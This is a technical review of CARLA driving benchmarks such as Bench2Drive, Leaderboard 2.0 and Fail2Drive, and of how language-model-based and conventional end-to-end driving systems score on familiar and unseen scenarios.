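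If the penalty multiplier shrinks by a factor *I* per kilometre, a driver scores highest by stopping after −1 / ln *I* kilometres. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated *I* = 0.43 for TransFuser++ on the leaderboard's public validation routes, so its best stopping point is 1.18 km. When they made it stop after about a kilometre, it completed 11 percent of the route on average instead of 69, and its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. On routes of this length, *I* would have to be at least 0.907 for finishing to give the highest score. A driver whose only fault was hitting vehicles would meet that threshold with at most about one collision every 5 km.

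Renz and colleagues used the same trick with SimLingo-BASE, the smaller, language-free version of SimLingo that they entered in Leaderboard 2.0. After 2,100 metres, their software stopped the car as soon as its wheels were nearly straight, so that it would not park in the middle of a junction. This entry scored 6.87, the best result on the sensor track at the time. The same model scored 4.49 when it stopped after 1,800 metres and 6.35 after 2,400.

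The score varied about as much by chance as it did with the stopping distance. Renz and colleagues submitted the 2,100-metre version three times and got 6.9, 5.5 and 5.3. Their published 33 percent lead over TransFuser++, which scored 5.18, uses the best of those runs. The mean gives a lead of about 14 percent. The gain of about 40 percent from planning a path as well as timed points also comes from this leaderboard. The score rose from 3.21 to 4.49, a smaller difference than the one between the best and worst of the three identical submissions. However, collisions with static objects fell to zero, as one would expect from better steering.

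Under the 2.1 formula, the driver with a collision every 2 km gets about 22 for finishing and 16.5 for stopping at 3.9 km. Driving further now raises the score at any steady rate of infractions, but only slightly for a very bad driver. A car that hits a vehicle every 200 metres gets 2.8 for finishing and 2.7 for stopping at 3.9 km. The organisers advise against comparing 2.0 scores with 2.1 scores, and many research papers still use the multiplied factors.

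### Long routes

Leaderboard 2.0 rewards reliability over a long distance. Its public training routes average 8.7 km and its validation routes 12.4 km, and each contains around 100 scenarios of 38 types, so the car meets a hazard roughly every 100 metres. The test routes are secret. Many scenarios require high speed or a swerve out of the lane, unlike those in the previous version. TransFuser, a leading system on that version, dropped from 66.3 to 0.58 when run on Leaderboard 2.0 without retraining. Even the expert PDM-Lite scored only 40.2 on the validation routes.

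Longest6 v2 is an intermediate test, with 36 routes of up to about two kilometres in six of CARLA's older towns. Its routes are public, so researchers can run it on their own computers, but it is slow. According to *BLUE*, one full evaluation of SimLingo takes 119 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

LangAuto tests whether a driving system can follow a route given in ordinary English instead of GPS points. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 along with LMDrive, an early language-based driver. A few of the instructions are misleading. Removing the GPS points also removes a hidden aid, because the points lie on the road and a car that has drifted can recover by heading for the next one.

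SimLingo performed about equally well on short routes whether it was given GPS points or short commands such as "turn right". Renz and colleagues tested both on Bench2Drive, where it scored 85.1 with the points and 86.1 with the commands. That difference is within the variation between training runs with different random seeds. However, CARLA's commands are much simpler than LangAuto's sentences, so this result is little evidence of how SimLingo would handle harder instructions.

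### Short routes with one hazard each

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *Bench2Drive* partly because scores on long routes vary so much by chance. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with a single scenario, and five routes for each of 44 scenario types. A crash on one route can't affect the result of another, and the routes are too short for stopping early to improve the score.

Bench2Drive also reports a success rate (SR), the share of routes that the car finishes in time without a counted infraction. It groups the routes under five skills. SimLingo's success rate was 54 percent on merging, 57 percent on overtaking, 88 percent on emergency braking, 53 percent on giving way and 82 percent on traffic signs.

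A low score for a skill can reflect missing sensors rather than poor judgment. In one giving-way scenario, an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, and Zimmerlin and colleagues explain that TransFuser++ fails there because it has no rear camera. SimLingo and BLUE, which see only the road ahead, both succeed on about half of the giving-way routes. BevAD, a language-free system with six cameras, succeeds on 77 percent. HiP-AD also has six cameras but succeeds on only 40 percent, so a rear view helps only if the system has learned to use it.

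The benchmark leaves the penalty for slow driving out of its driving score and reports speed separately, as "efficiency". According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, it also relaxes the time limit, and the same model scores systematically higher under these rules than under CARLA's own. A very cautious car could exploit this by driving slowly, but SimLingo doesn't, since its efficiency is 259, twice that of UniAD.

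### Bench2Drive results over time

In the table, the scores for UniAD and TransFuser++ come from Zimmerlin and colleagues, and those for TFv6 and BridgeDrive come from *BridgeGuard* (2026). Both Zimmerlin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues list the score for PDM-Lite. The other scores come from the papers that introduced the systems. TFv6 is the successor to TransFuser++ that Nguyen and colleagues trained on drives from their more limited expert. BLUE is SimLingo with a small added network that determines when to generate text.

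| System | Score reported | Uses a language model? | DS | SR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 2024 | No | 45.8 | 16.4 |
| TransFuser++ | 2024 | No | 84.2 | 67.3 |
| SimLingo | 2025 | Yes | 85.1 | 67.3 |
| TFv6 | 2025 | No | 95.2 | 86.8 |
| BLUE | 2026 | Yes | 90.6 | 76.2 |
| BridgeDrive, trained on LEAD data | 2026 | No | 96.3 | 89.3 |
| BridgeGuard | October 2026 | No | 96.8 | 89.8 |
| ROSE-Drive with AutoMoT | November 2026 | Yes | 97.7 | 92.7 |
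| *PDM-Lite (expert with hidden data)* | 2024 | No | 97.0 | 92.3 |

UniAD's score may understate how well it plans. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that the benchmark's default controller, which UniAD and other systems use, can override the steering implied by a model's waypoints.

Scores have more than doubled in two years, and language-free systems account for much of the rise. ROSE-Drive, a language-based system, has the highest score in the table, but hand-built skills do some of its driving. It is a layer of software around an existing driver, in this case AutoMoT, which is itself a vision-language-action model. A small vision-language model proposes a driving task based on the scene, such as passing an obstacle. Hand-built skills then take over the steering, the speed or both, and AutoMoT controls whatever they don't.

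Huang and colleagues improved those skills using recordings of failures, some of which came from Bench2Drive's own test routes. On the routes they kept out of development, AutoMoT alone scored 97.6 and ROSE-Drive scored 97.9. For development, they had picked routes that were hard for AutoMoT, so the remaining routes were easy and left almost no room to improve. The small gain therefore doesn't show that the skills only work on the routes used to develop them.

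A newer version of the benchmark, v0.0.4, allows a better check because it has 220 new routes with the same 44 scenario types. Before making any changes for these routes, Huang and colleagues ran the version of ROSE-Drive developed on the old ones, and it raised AutoMoT's score from 84.3 to 95.1. The improvement therefore carries over to new layouts. The score of 95.1 is also a fairer measure of how well the system drives than 97.7, although the two come from different routes.

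The new routes also reversed a ranking. AutoMoT beat SimLingo by 89.7 to 85.1 on the old set but lost by 84.3 to 86.6 on the new one. Both sets used the same scenario types, so AutoMoT's 4.6-point lead on the old set depended on the choice of routes.

Differences among the top systems are smaller still. *MOVER* (2026) adds a component to BridgeDrive and reports a score of 96.5, averaged over three training seeds, compared with 95.9 for a simpler version of the component. The 0.6 gain is not statistically significant. In the same study, one run of the unmodified BridgeDrive scored 95.4, a point below its published mean. The order of BridgeDrive, BridgeGuard and MOVER is therefore unsettled.

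Bench2Drive has little room left to separate good driving systems. ROSE-Drive succeeds on 204 of the 220 routes and PDM-Lite on 203, and that one route is worth 0.45 points of success rate. Most of the recent systems learn by imitating an expert, and PDM-Lite fails 17 routes even though it is given the position of everything around it.

### Why one driver scores 85, 22 and 7

Scores on Bench2Drive, Longest6 v2 and Leaderboard 2.0 can't be compared with one another, even though all three scales run to 100. SimLingo scores 85 on Bench2Drive and 22 on Longest6 v2, while SimLingo-BASE scores 86 on Bench2Drive and 6.87 on Leaderboard 2.0.

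Most of the drop to 22 could come from the way score reductions multiply over a route. On Bench2Drive, SimLingo keeps an average of 85 percent of the possible score when it meets one hazard. If it met nine such hazards on a single route and each cut the score by the same factor, it would keep 0.85⁹, or 23 percent. A driver can therefore score well on short routes and poorly on longer ones, even if the longer routes contain no new kinds of hazards and its driving doesn't get worse.

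Systems that score about the same on short routes can perform differently on long ones, so multiplication does not explain everything. HiP-AD scores 86.8 on Bench2Drive, slightly more than SimLingo, but only 7 on Longest6 v2, where it completes 56 percent of the average route and SimLingo completes 70 percent. Long routes seem to expose weaknesses that 150-metre routes don't, perhaps in recovering from a mistake or starting again after a stop.

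The score of 6.87 is low partly because the car stopped on purpose after about 18 percent of the route, which limited its score to about 18 even with perfect driving. Over the distance it drove, its average penalty multiplier was 0.42 (higher is better), slightly better than SimLingo's 0.38 on Longest6 v2. Scores on the secret leaderboard routes also include a penalty for slow driving, which Bench2Drive leaves out.

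Longer routes still leave much room for improvement, and completing a two-kilometre trip is closer to what matters to a passenger than handling a single hazard well. *BLUE* raises SimLingo's score on Longest6 v2 from 22 to 36. Huang and colleagues did not use Longest6 v2 during development, and the final version of ROSE-Drive scored 47 on it with SimLingo and 52 with AutoMoT.

### Closed-loop tests for general vision-language models

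The systems in the table output waypoints or controls that CARLA can use. Many vision-language models can only answer in words, so a closed-loop test needs a way to convert their answers into waypoints or controls.

Bench2ADVLM, a benchmark from 2025, uses a second vision-language model to translate high-level commands from the model under test into standard actions that the simulator can carry out. Existing models still drove poorly in its closed-loop tests. A low score is hard to attribute to the model under test, because a bad translation could also cause it.

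*DriveHierarchy* (2026) gives the model a front-camera image, a view from above and directions, and the model has to output the low-level controls itself, without a translator. The benchmark runs 100 scenarios in CARLA together with the traffic simulator SUMO, and its score combines route completion, safety and efficiency. Chatbot-style models don't usually output controls as numbers, so a poor result may show that the model can't turn a sensible decision into a steering angle. The view from above also makes perception easier than it would be in a car.

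The project page of Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2Drive* introduced Bench2Drive-VL in October 2025 as closed-loop question answering. The model still answers questions about driving scenes, but the car's own behaviour shapes those scenes, so the questions may be about a situation that a good driver would have avoided.

### Why the hazards are mostly familiar

Bench2Drive's scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, are mostly in-distribution for the systems in the table, although papers often describe them as edge cases.

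The training data that Jia and colleagues provide with the benchmark covers the same 44 scenario types as the test. Researchers who record their own data cover much the same scenarios. Zimmerlin and colleagues collected 50 training routes for each scenario type in one town. Renz and colleagues cut the leaderboard's long public routes into short ones around single hazards, like the test routes, and recorded extra drives of the rarer scenario types. SimLingo is therefore trained on many examples of PDM-Lite driving around construction sites before it is tested.

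Bench2Drive's routes also lie in towns that the systems have seen in training, so Zimmerlin and colleagues call it a "training" benchmark. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) makes the same point and compares the set-up to a self-driving service confined to a mapped area. This is reasonable to test, since robotaxis work that way, but it doesn't show how well a system drives in a new place.

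SimLingo scored 86.6 on the new routes of v0.0.4, slightly more than on the old ones, so its benchmark score did not come simply from memorizing 220 routes. It can handle a familiar type of hazard in a new location.

Driving is harder in an unfamiliar town. Zimmerlin and colleagues trained one version of TransFuser++ with data from Town 13 and another without it, then tested both on the town's long validation routes. Without the data, the share of the route that the car completed fell from 69 to 50 percent, and the score with early stopping fell from 5.1 to 3.7. Both versions had trained on the types of hazard in the test, so the comparison measures the effect of a new map, though some of the loss may come from having less training data overall. To measure the effect of new hazards, Fail2Drive provides routes with objects and events that are missing from the training data.

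## Familiar scenarios compared with unseen ones in CARLA

Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair follow the same street in the same traffic. One is standard CARLA, and the other contains one deliberate change, such as an animal crossing the road where a pedestrian would normally cross. If a driving system usually passes the standard route and fails the changed one, the change is probably the reason.

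### How the pairs work

All the routes are in Town 13, a map of about 100 square kilometres with residential, industrial and rural areas. They average 219 metres, and the altered ones cover 17 new kinds of scenario in four groups.

| Group | Kinds of scenario | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | 4 | Trucks block the whole road | Stop and wait |
| Steering around obstacles | 3 | A construction site has lost its warning sign | Go around it |
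| Braking | 5 | An animal crosses the road | Slow down or stop |
| Distractions | 5 | A construction site lies beside the road | Drive on |

The rules forbid training on the new routes, scenarios or objects, but they allow pretraining on anything else. A language model can therefore use what it learned from the internet about zebras or hay bales.

To check that the routes can be solved, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rule-based expert PDM-Lite to handle the new scenarios. It passed 97.0 percent of the familiar routes and 95.3 percent of the altered ones. The researchers knew what the car would meet when they wrote the extra rules, so these results don't show that rule-based driving generalizes.

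Fail2Drive uses Bench2Drive's driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), and combines them in a harmonic mean (HM):

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

The harmonic mean (HM) of the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) is closer to the lower of the two, and it is zero for a driver that never succeeds, whatever its DS. On the altered routes, SimLingo had a DS of 71.7 and an SR of 55.0, which gives an HM of 62.2.

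Using DS and SR together is useful because DS alone penalizes crashes lightly. A car that hits a static object and then finishes the route without another infraction still scores 65. SimLingo's DS fell by 13 percent between the familiar and the altered routes, and its SR fell by 31 percent.

### How far performance fell

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned drivers, each with three random seeds. From familiar to unseen scenarios, success rates fell by an average of 15 percentage points, or 22.8 percent relative to each driver's rate on familiar scenarios. SimLingo fell from 79.3 to 55.0 percent and TransFuser++ from 78.5 to 61.1 percent.

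PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, from 85.0 to 58.0 percent. It reads the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so its failures come from how it uses that information rather than from poor vision.

The next table gives the HM on the altered routes for the four drivers that did well on the familiar ones, with the change from the familiar routes in brackets.

| Driver | New behaviour | Steering around obstacles | Braking | Distractions |
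|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 31.2 (−64%) | 45.9 (−32%) | 71.1 (−9%) | 86.8 (−6%) |
| TransFuser++ | 47.2 (−44%) | 40.4 (−31%) | 77.0 (−8%) | 93.7 (−2%) |
| HiP-AD | 42.6 (−47%) | 40.8 (−27%) | 70.9 (−6%) | 82.3 (+4%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 36.7 (−60%) | 36.2 (−44%) | 86.6 (−6%) | 82.9 (−14%) |
| *Average change* | −54% | −34% | −7% | −4% |

The drivers did fairly well when a new object required ordinary braking or no response. They did much worse when they had to take an action that was rare or absent in their training.

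The 54 percent drop should be interpreted with care because not every familiar route contains a hazard. The familiar version of the animal route has a pedestrian crossing, so the car has to brake in both versions. But the familiar version of a blocked road is an open road, so the drop there combines the effect of adding a hazard with the effect of the hazard being new. A driver might have lost some points to a familiar hazard too. Still, stopping for a stationary truck isn't difficult, so difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain losses this large.

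### Blocked roads and people in the lane

The wall with a photograph of a road on it belongs to the new-behaviour group. The correct response is to stop for 60 seconds, after which the simulator removes the wall. On the wall routes, HM fell from around 100 to zero for all four drivers, so none of them passed a single run.

One wall in five was plain brick, so the photograph can't explain every crash. In one run, SimLingo reacted to a wall by trying to change lanes to get past it, and crashed. Standard CARLA training includes only obstacles that a car can pass. TransFuser++ also failed despite having LiDAR, which doesn't help if the network hasn't learned how to respond to the readings.

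Other routes block the road with trucks, vans or hay bales, without any visual trick. On these routes, PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 percent of its HM and TransFuser++ lost 26.7 percent. In one crash, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed. A language model that only improved object recognition would not have prevented that crash.

SimLingo did especially badly when a small group of pedestrians walked ahead of it in its own lane. Its HM fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87 percent of runs. It often planned to slow down, but its commentary described a car or a cyclist that wasn't there. Gerstenecker and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the sentences in its training data.

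That reading is plausible, and it is a bad sign for using the commentary to explain the driving. But the false sentence may not have caused the collisions, since SimLingo might have followed the pedestrians just as closely without writing anything. The only way to find out is to rerun the same routes with the commentary turned off.

### Obstacles without the usual cues

The hardest routes in the steering group contain obstacles built from objects that standard CARLA scenarios don't use as obstacles. TransFuser++ had an HM of 22.8 on them, and the other three drivers had between 11 and 12. The obstacles were large and plainly visible, and in one case TransFuser++ drew no box around an obstacle that shows clearly in the LiDAR scan. Many of the new objects come from the same source as CARLA's own, so unfamiliar graphics are probably not the main cause of the failures.

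The construction sites give a better idea of what the drivers had learned, because Gerstenecker and colleagues removed one cue at a time:

- Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from an HM of 33.2 to zero.
- SimLingo fell only from 75.7 to 56.1.
- PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero when the cones were missing, although the large warning sign was still there.

PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones, and TransFuser++ in response to the sign's appearance in a LiDAR scan. Neither had learned the general rule that a car should go around obstacles.

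This is the most encouraging result for SimLingo, which also had the highest score of the four drivers for steering around altered obstacles in general (45.9). Its pretraining on images and text may have helped it recognize a construction site without the sign. But SimLingo also has no LiDAR, so it could not have learned to depend on the sign's LiDAR signature. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the collapse of TransFuser++ to that dependence.

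Parked cars at odd angles caused a milder problem. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often perceived these cars in the usual orientation for CARLA, regardless of their actual angle. They sometimes got past the cars anyway, which shows that a driving system can pass a route despite misperceiving what is on it.

### New objects and familiar responses

The braking group shows some generalization. When animals replaced pedestrians, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, which stand on long legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. Both systems seem to have learned a category broader than CARLA's pedestrian models, but still tied to an upright shape.

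SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 relied on a shortcut at junctions. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the self-driving car's right of way, and both models collided more often when an ordinary car did so.

Some penalties in this group overstate the danger. Stickers and snow on stop signs raised SimLingo's stop-sign infractions from 6 to 33 percent of scenarios. SimLingo still stopped, but too far from the line for CARLA to count it.

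Distractions produced the opposite bias. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10 percent slower on these altered routes, and SimLingo often prepared to change lanes for a construction site beside the road before carrying on. PlanT 2.0 made a wide detour around a mailbox on the centre line. Much of this hesitation does not lower the score under Bench2Drive's rules.

### When a small drop means a bad driver

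ORION, a driver with a language model and six cameras, lost only 7.7 percent of its HM on the altered routes, a third of SimLingo's loss. But it had already failed nearly half of the familiar routes, so it had fewer passes to lose. ORION's smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean that it generalizes better, since it passed 46 percent of the altered routes while SimLingo passed 55 percent.

The results for weak drivers are even stranger. The DS of TCP, a simple driver with one camera, fell by only 0.8 percent, from 24.7 to 24.5, while UniAD's HM for steering around obstacles rose by 84 percent, from about 7 to 13.

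A more informative measure would be how often a driver failed the altered route, counting only pairs in which it passed the familiar one. Without that measure, the relative drop is best read alongside the absolute scores. The table below gives both for the original results and for four drivers that *BLUE* added later: BridgeDrive, TFv6, BevAD and BLUE itself.

| Driver | Uses a language model? | SR, familiar (%) | SR, altered (%) | HM, altered | Change in HM |
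|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | No | 95.0 | 75.0 | 78.3 | −16.0% |
| TFv6 | No | 93.3 | 70.7 | 74.8 | −18.4% |
| BevAD | No | 83.3 | 68.7 | 74.9 | −12.2% |
| TransFuser++ | No | 78.5 | 61.1 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| BLUE | Yes | 84.0 | 59.0 | 65.6 | −22.7% |
| PlanT 2.0 | No | 85.0 | 58.0 | 64.8 | −25.0% |
| HiP-AD | No | 70.7 | 56.7 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | Yes | 79.3 | 55.0 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
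| ORION | Yes | 52.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
| TCP | No | 39.1 | 31.4 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | No | 36.3 | 27.6 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| *Extended PDM-Lite (expert)* | No | 97.0 | 95.3 | 94.6 | −1.7% |

BridgeDrive is the best learned driver in both columns, though it fails a quarter of the altered routes. Its driving score on Bench2Drive is within a point of PDM-Lite's, but there is a 20-point gap between the two drivers on Fail2Drive's altered routes.

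### Do the language-based drivers generalize better?

In the two closest matches, the language-based drivers, BLUE and SimLingo, lose more on altered routes than other drivers with similar pass rates on familiar ones. BLUE and BevAD both pass about 84 percent of the familiar routes, but BLUE falls to 59 percent on the altered ones and BevAD to 69 percent. SimLingo and TransFuser++ both start at about 79 percent and fall to 55 and 61 percent. If general knowledge from pretraining helped with unusual scenes, the language-based drivers should have lost less.

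These comparisons are weaker evidence against language models than they appear. BevAD uses six cameras and TransFuser++ uses LiDAR, while BLUE and SimLingo use only a front view. BLUE is SimLingo with an added gate for its text, so both comparisons test essentially the same language-based driver. Its language model is very small by current standards, and training on CARLA may have erased some of its earlier knowledge.

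The results count against the claim that pretraining helps SimLingo handle unexpected situations, but they provide little evidence about what a much larger model could do. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude only that such pretraining alone does not necessarily help.

BLUE's gate raised SimLingo's success rate by 4.7 points on the familiar routes and by 4.0 on the altered ones, and the relative drop between the two hardly changed. Writing text on fewer frames seems to have made SimLingo a slightly better driver overall but no less sensitive to novelty.

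### More driving practice

More driving practice did narrow the gap. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive CARLA's public training routes and make its own mistakes. An expert took over after an infraction or, in separate runs, shortly before a crash became unavoidable, and the researchers recorded how the expert recovered. They also worked out what the expert would have done during the two seconds before an infraction. They then retrained the model on about 51,000 of these examples, mixed with some of its original data.

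The retrained model passed 66 percent of Fail2Drive's altered routes, compared with 55 percent for SimLingo, while its success rate on the familiar routes barely changed (80.0 percent, from 79.3). When something blocked the whole road, the retrained model slowed down and stopped, whereas SimLingo often kept its speed. The training routes contain no fully blocked road. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general tendency to slow down when its path is obstructed.

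Part of the gain on unusual scenes may come from replacing SimLingo's backbone with a newer one, Qwen3-VL-2B, although the two performed about equally well in a preliminary comparison. The added training consisted of driving examples, so a good part of SimLingo's weakness probably came from gaps in its driving data.

ROSE-Drive, the layer of hand-built skills that Huang and colleagues put around existing driving models, produced larger gains. They first tested it on Fail2Drive without changing it for that benchmark. Averaged over familiar and altered routes, SimLingo's success rate rose from 67.2 to 80.0 percent and AutoMoT's from 64.0 to 82.0 percent.

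Huang and colleagues then revised the system using 68 of the 200 routes, and the averages rose to 92.0 percent with SimLingo and 96.5 percent with BridgeDrive. The BridgeDrive version must have passed roughly 93 percent or more of the altered routes, since it would need that to average 96.5 percent even if it passed every familiar one.

By then, however, the scenarios were no longer new to the system. The driving models kept their weights, but coding agents had studied runs on the benchmark and rewritten the skills around the models. Under Fail2Drive's rules, the benchmark is strictly a held-out test set. It is debatable whether rewriting code breaks the ban on training, but much as training would, it keeps the score from measuring how the system handles unseen scenarios.

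Huang and colleagues kept 132 routes out of development, which gives a partial check on generalization. AutoMoT passed 68.9 percent of them on its own and 94.7 percent with ROSE-Drive. Those routes probably include many of the same kinds of scenario in other places, so the results from before the revision are better evidence of generalization. Those earlier results can't be credited to ROSE-Drive's language component, because the system also gives SimLingo a LiDAR and hand-written manoeuvres.

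### One town and hand-picked surprises

The 22.8 percent average depends on which surprises the benchmark includes. With more distractions and fewer blocked roads, the same drivers would have had a smaller average. Nobody knows how often a real car would meet each of these events, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much worse a car drives when something unusual happens on a real road.

The designers may also have chosen events based on what they already knew. The same three researchers built PlanT 2.0 and had found in open-loop tests that it overreacts to traffic cones. Some of the new routes include construction sites that require no reaction, which would expose that weakness. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the comparison between PlanT 2.0 and other drivers a little less fair.

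All the routes are in one town. The pairing keeps this from biasing comparisons, but a driver might handle the same surprise differently on another map.

The simulated graphics matter more for language models because their general knowledge of what things look like comes largely from real photographs, so they may not recognize a computer-drawn crocodile. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. It is doubtful that it is necessary for a model that recognizes real animals better than drawn ones.

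### Hard routes picked from a familiar benchmark

Building new scenarios takes a modified simulator and a lot of work. An easier option is to pick the Bench2Drive routes that look rare or dangerous and report the results on them separately.

Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, tested their driver, also called SteerVLA, on a subset named Bench2Drive-LongTail. Its 80 routes cover 11 kinds of scenario that they judged to be long-tail, including construction zones, jaywalkers and illegally parked vehicles. SteerVLA uses two models. One reasons about the scene and writes a detailed instruction, such as to accelerate cautiously with a slight left adjustment, and the other turns it into waypoints.

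On the subset, SteerVLA's driving score was 91.9 and SimLingo's was 83.9, a lead of 8.0 points. On the full benchmark, SteerVLA led by 4.8 points (90.7 to 85.9). Gao and colleagues conclude that grounded reasoning improves generalization in long-tail scenarios.

The subset can't support that conclusion, because SteerVLA trained on SimLingo's dataset, which covers these kinds of scenarios. The published averages imply that SteerVLA scored about 90.0 on the other 140 routes, slightly less than on the supposedly long-tail ones, so the subset was no harder for it than the rest of the benchmark.

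Nearly all of the lead on the subset comes from 25 routes:

| Scenario | Routes | SimLingo DS | SteerVLA DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.7 | 96.5 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.9 | 86.3 |
| Blocked intersection | 5 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| The other eight kinds | 55 | 91.1 | 91.4 |

SteerVLA did slightly worse than SimLingo with jaywalkers (95 versus 100). Its gains elsewhere are still useful, because a car needs to get around an accident safely whether or not it was trained on that scenario. They are evidence of better driving in difficult but familiar situations.

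Gao and colleagues also used the full benchmark to test which parts of the design helped. Switching from SimLingo to the two-model design with the same language labels raised the driving score from 85.9 to 88.8. More detailed instructions and reasoning text in the training data raised it to 90.7. The second gain is more relevant to language because the architecture stayed the same. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning text from that of the more detailed instructions, or show whether either helps in unseen scenarios. In their failure analysis, Gao and colleagues report that SteerVLA often can't recover once a mistake has put it in a situation unlike its training data.

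Subsets like this one are reasonable to use because anyone with Bench2Drive results can compute the score without new simulations, and real cars have to handle these hazards. A company would train its cars on every hazard it knew about, so performance on practised hazards is a large part of safety. But calling a subset "long-tail" can mislead readers into thinking that the driver had never encountered anything like it.

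In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim based on a much smaller test. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on driving questions, then let it drive in a virtual-reality simulator. When it got stuck or crashed, they replayed the scene with a human in a headset, who took over before the danger. Each takeover gave them a bad action by the model and a better one by the human, and they trained the model to prefer the human's. This method is attractive because the model's own failures determine which rare situations it practises.

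The refined model reached a driving score of 72.2 and a success rate of 50 percent. Fang and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier methods in long-tail scenarios by 8 points in driving score and 15 in success rate. But they tested it on Dev10, a subset of ten Bench2Drive routes, while the rival scores appear to come from the full set of 220. For instance, the 35 percent success rate they list for DriveTransformer matches the one *BLUE* lists for the full benchmark. The lead could therefore come from the difference in routes.

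The comparison of the model before and after the takeover training is sounder because both versions drove the same routes. Success rose from 20 to 50 percent, or from two of the ten routes to five. At least one of the routes closely resembled a virtual-reality scene used in the training. In that scene, a pedestrian ran out from roadside bushes, and the human driver had slowed down in advance because the view was blocked. On the Bench2Drive route, a pedestrian ran out in front of a stopped vehicle, and the refined model slowed down in the same way. Applying a lesson to a similar scene is useful, but the model had just practised this hazard.

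## Why comparing different systems does not isolate the effect of language

SimLingo has a driving score of 85.1 on Bench2Drive, compared with 49.3 for TCP-traj, an older driver with one camera and no language model. This gap of 36 points does not isolate the effect of the language model, because the two drivers also learned from different experts. TCP-traj, like the other early methods on the benchmark, imitated Think2Drive, a program that learned to drive by reinforcement learning. Think2Drive is not open-source, so Renz and colleagues could not use it to record new drives with the language labels they needed. They trained SimLingo on drives by another expert, PDM-Lite, instead.

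### How an old driver gained 14 points

Renz and colleagues retrained TCP-traj on SimLingo's driving data to find out how much the data mattered, and then tuned TCP-traj's controller. Efficiency in the table is Bench2Drive's measure of speed relative to nearby traffic.

| Version of TCP-traj | DS | SR (%) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think2Drive data | 49.3 | 20.5 | 79 |
| SimLingo's data | 45.7 | 18.6 | 75 |
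| SimLingo's data and a tuned controller | 63.5 | 37.8 | 228 |

The new data alone lowered the score, probably because PDM-Lite's top speed and acceleration differ from Think2Drive's and the old controller no longer suited the plans. With the tuned controller, the car drove about three times as fast relative to traffic and scored 14 points more than it had originally. The two changes closed about 40 percent of the gap to SimLingo without adding any language. Renz and colleagues did not report the tuned controller with the old data, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the 14 points.

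SimLingo-BASE, which has no language model, scores 85.9, slightly more than SimLingo, so the remaining 22 points aren't the effect of language either. But these two drivers also differ in ways other than language. SimLingo-BASE trained for 30 epochs and SimLingo for 14, and they have different image encoders and loss functions (the formula that training minimises). If any of those differences favoured SimLingo-BASE, they could be hiding a benefit from the language model.

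### What else changes along with the language model

A paper that introduces a language-based driver often also changes the expert or dataset, controller, sensors, image resolution, image encoder, output format, model size or training labels. Several teams have measured the effects of such changes on drivers without a language model. Nguyen and colleagues did so while turning TransFuser++ into TFv6, as did Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) while developing BevAD in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* Hamdan, Sima and colleagues (2025), in *ETA*, tested a driver that combines a large image encoder with a small planning network. All the scores below are from Bench2Drive.

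| Change | Tested by | DS before | DS after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert limited to what the student can sense | Nguyen and colleagues | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| 8,000 more training scenarios | Holtz and colleagues | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| LiDAR added to cameras | Nguyen and colleagues | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| Three upcoming or recent route points as input, up from one | Nguyen and colleagues | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| Different image encoder (EVA02-Base to CLIP ViT-L) | Hamdan and colleagues | 65.2 | 74.3 |
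| Coarser scene features for the planner | Holtz and colleagues | 66.9 | 82.6 |
| Separate path and speed outputs | Holtz and colleagues | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| Extra label marking where the car will go | Hamdan and colleagues | 70.0 | 74.3 |

SimLingo's lead over TransFuser++ on the same benchmark is 0.9 points, smaller than any gain in the table.

The largest gain came from giving the planner less detail. An early version of BevAD's planner read a top-down grid of the scene, 100 by 100 cells. Holtz and colleagues cut off the sides of the grid and merged each block of four by four cells, and the success rate rose from 36 to 57 percent. They suspect the original planner had learned accidental patterns, such as landmarks memorised in training. The planner's average error against the expert's trajectory barely changed (1.45 metres before, 1.43 after), so an open-loop test would not have shown the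 improvement. Merging blocks of five by five cells instead brought the score back down to 66.4.

These gains can't simply be added up and subtracted from a language-based driver's lead, because the effect of a change depends on the rest of the system. Separate path and speed outputs, which SimLingo also has, added 5.4 points when BevAD's planner computed its plan directly, and failures from bad path planning fell by more than two thirds. When the planner used diffusion, which refines random noise into a plan, the same change added only 1.1 points, less than the variation between runs. Chance could explain much of the 40 percent gain SimLingo-BASE got from the same format, so Holtz and colleagues' result with the direct planner is better evidence that the format helps.

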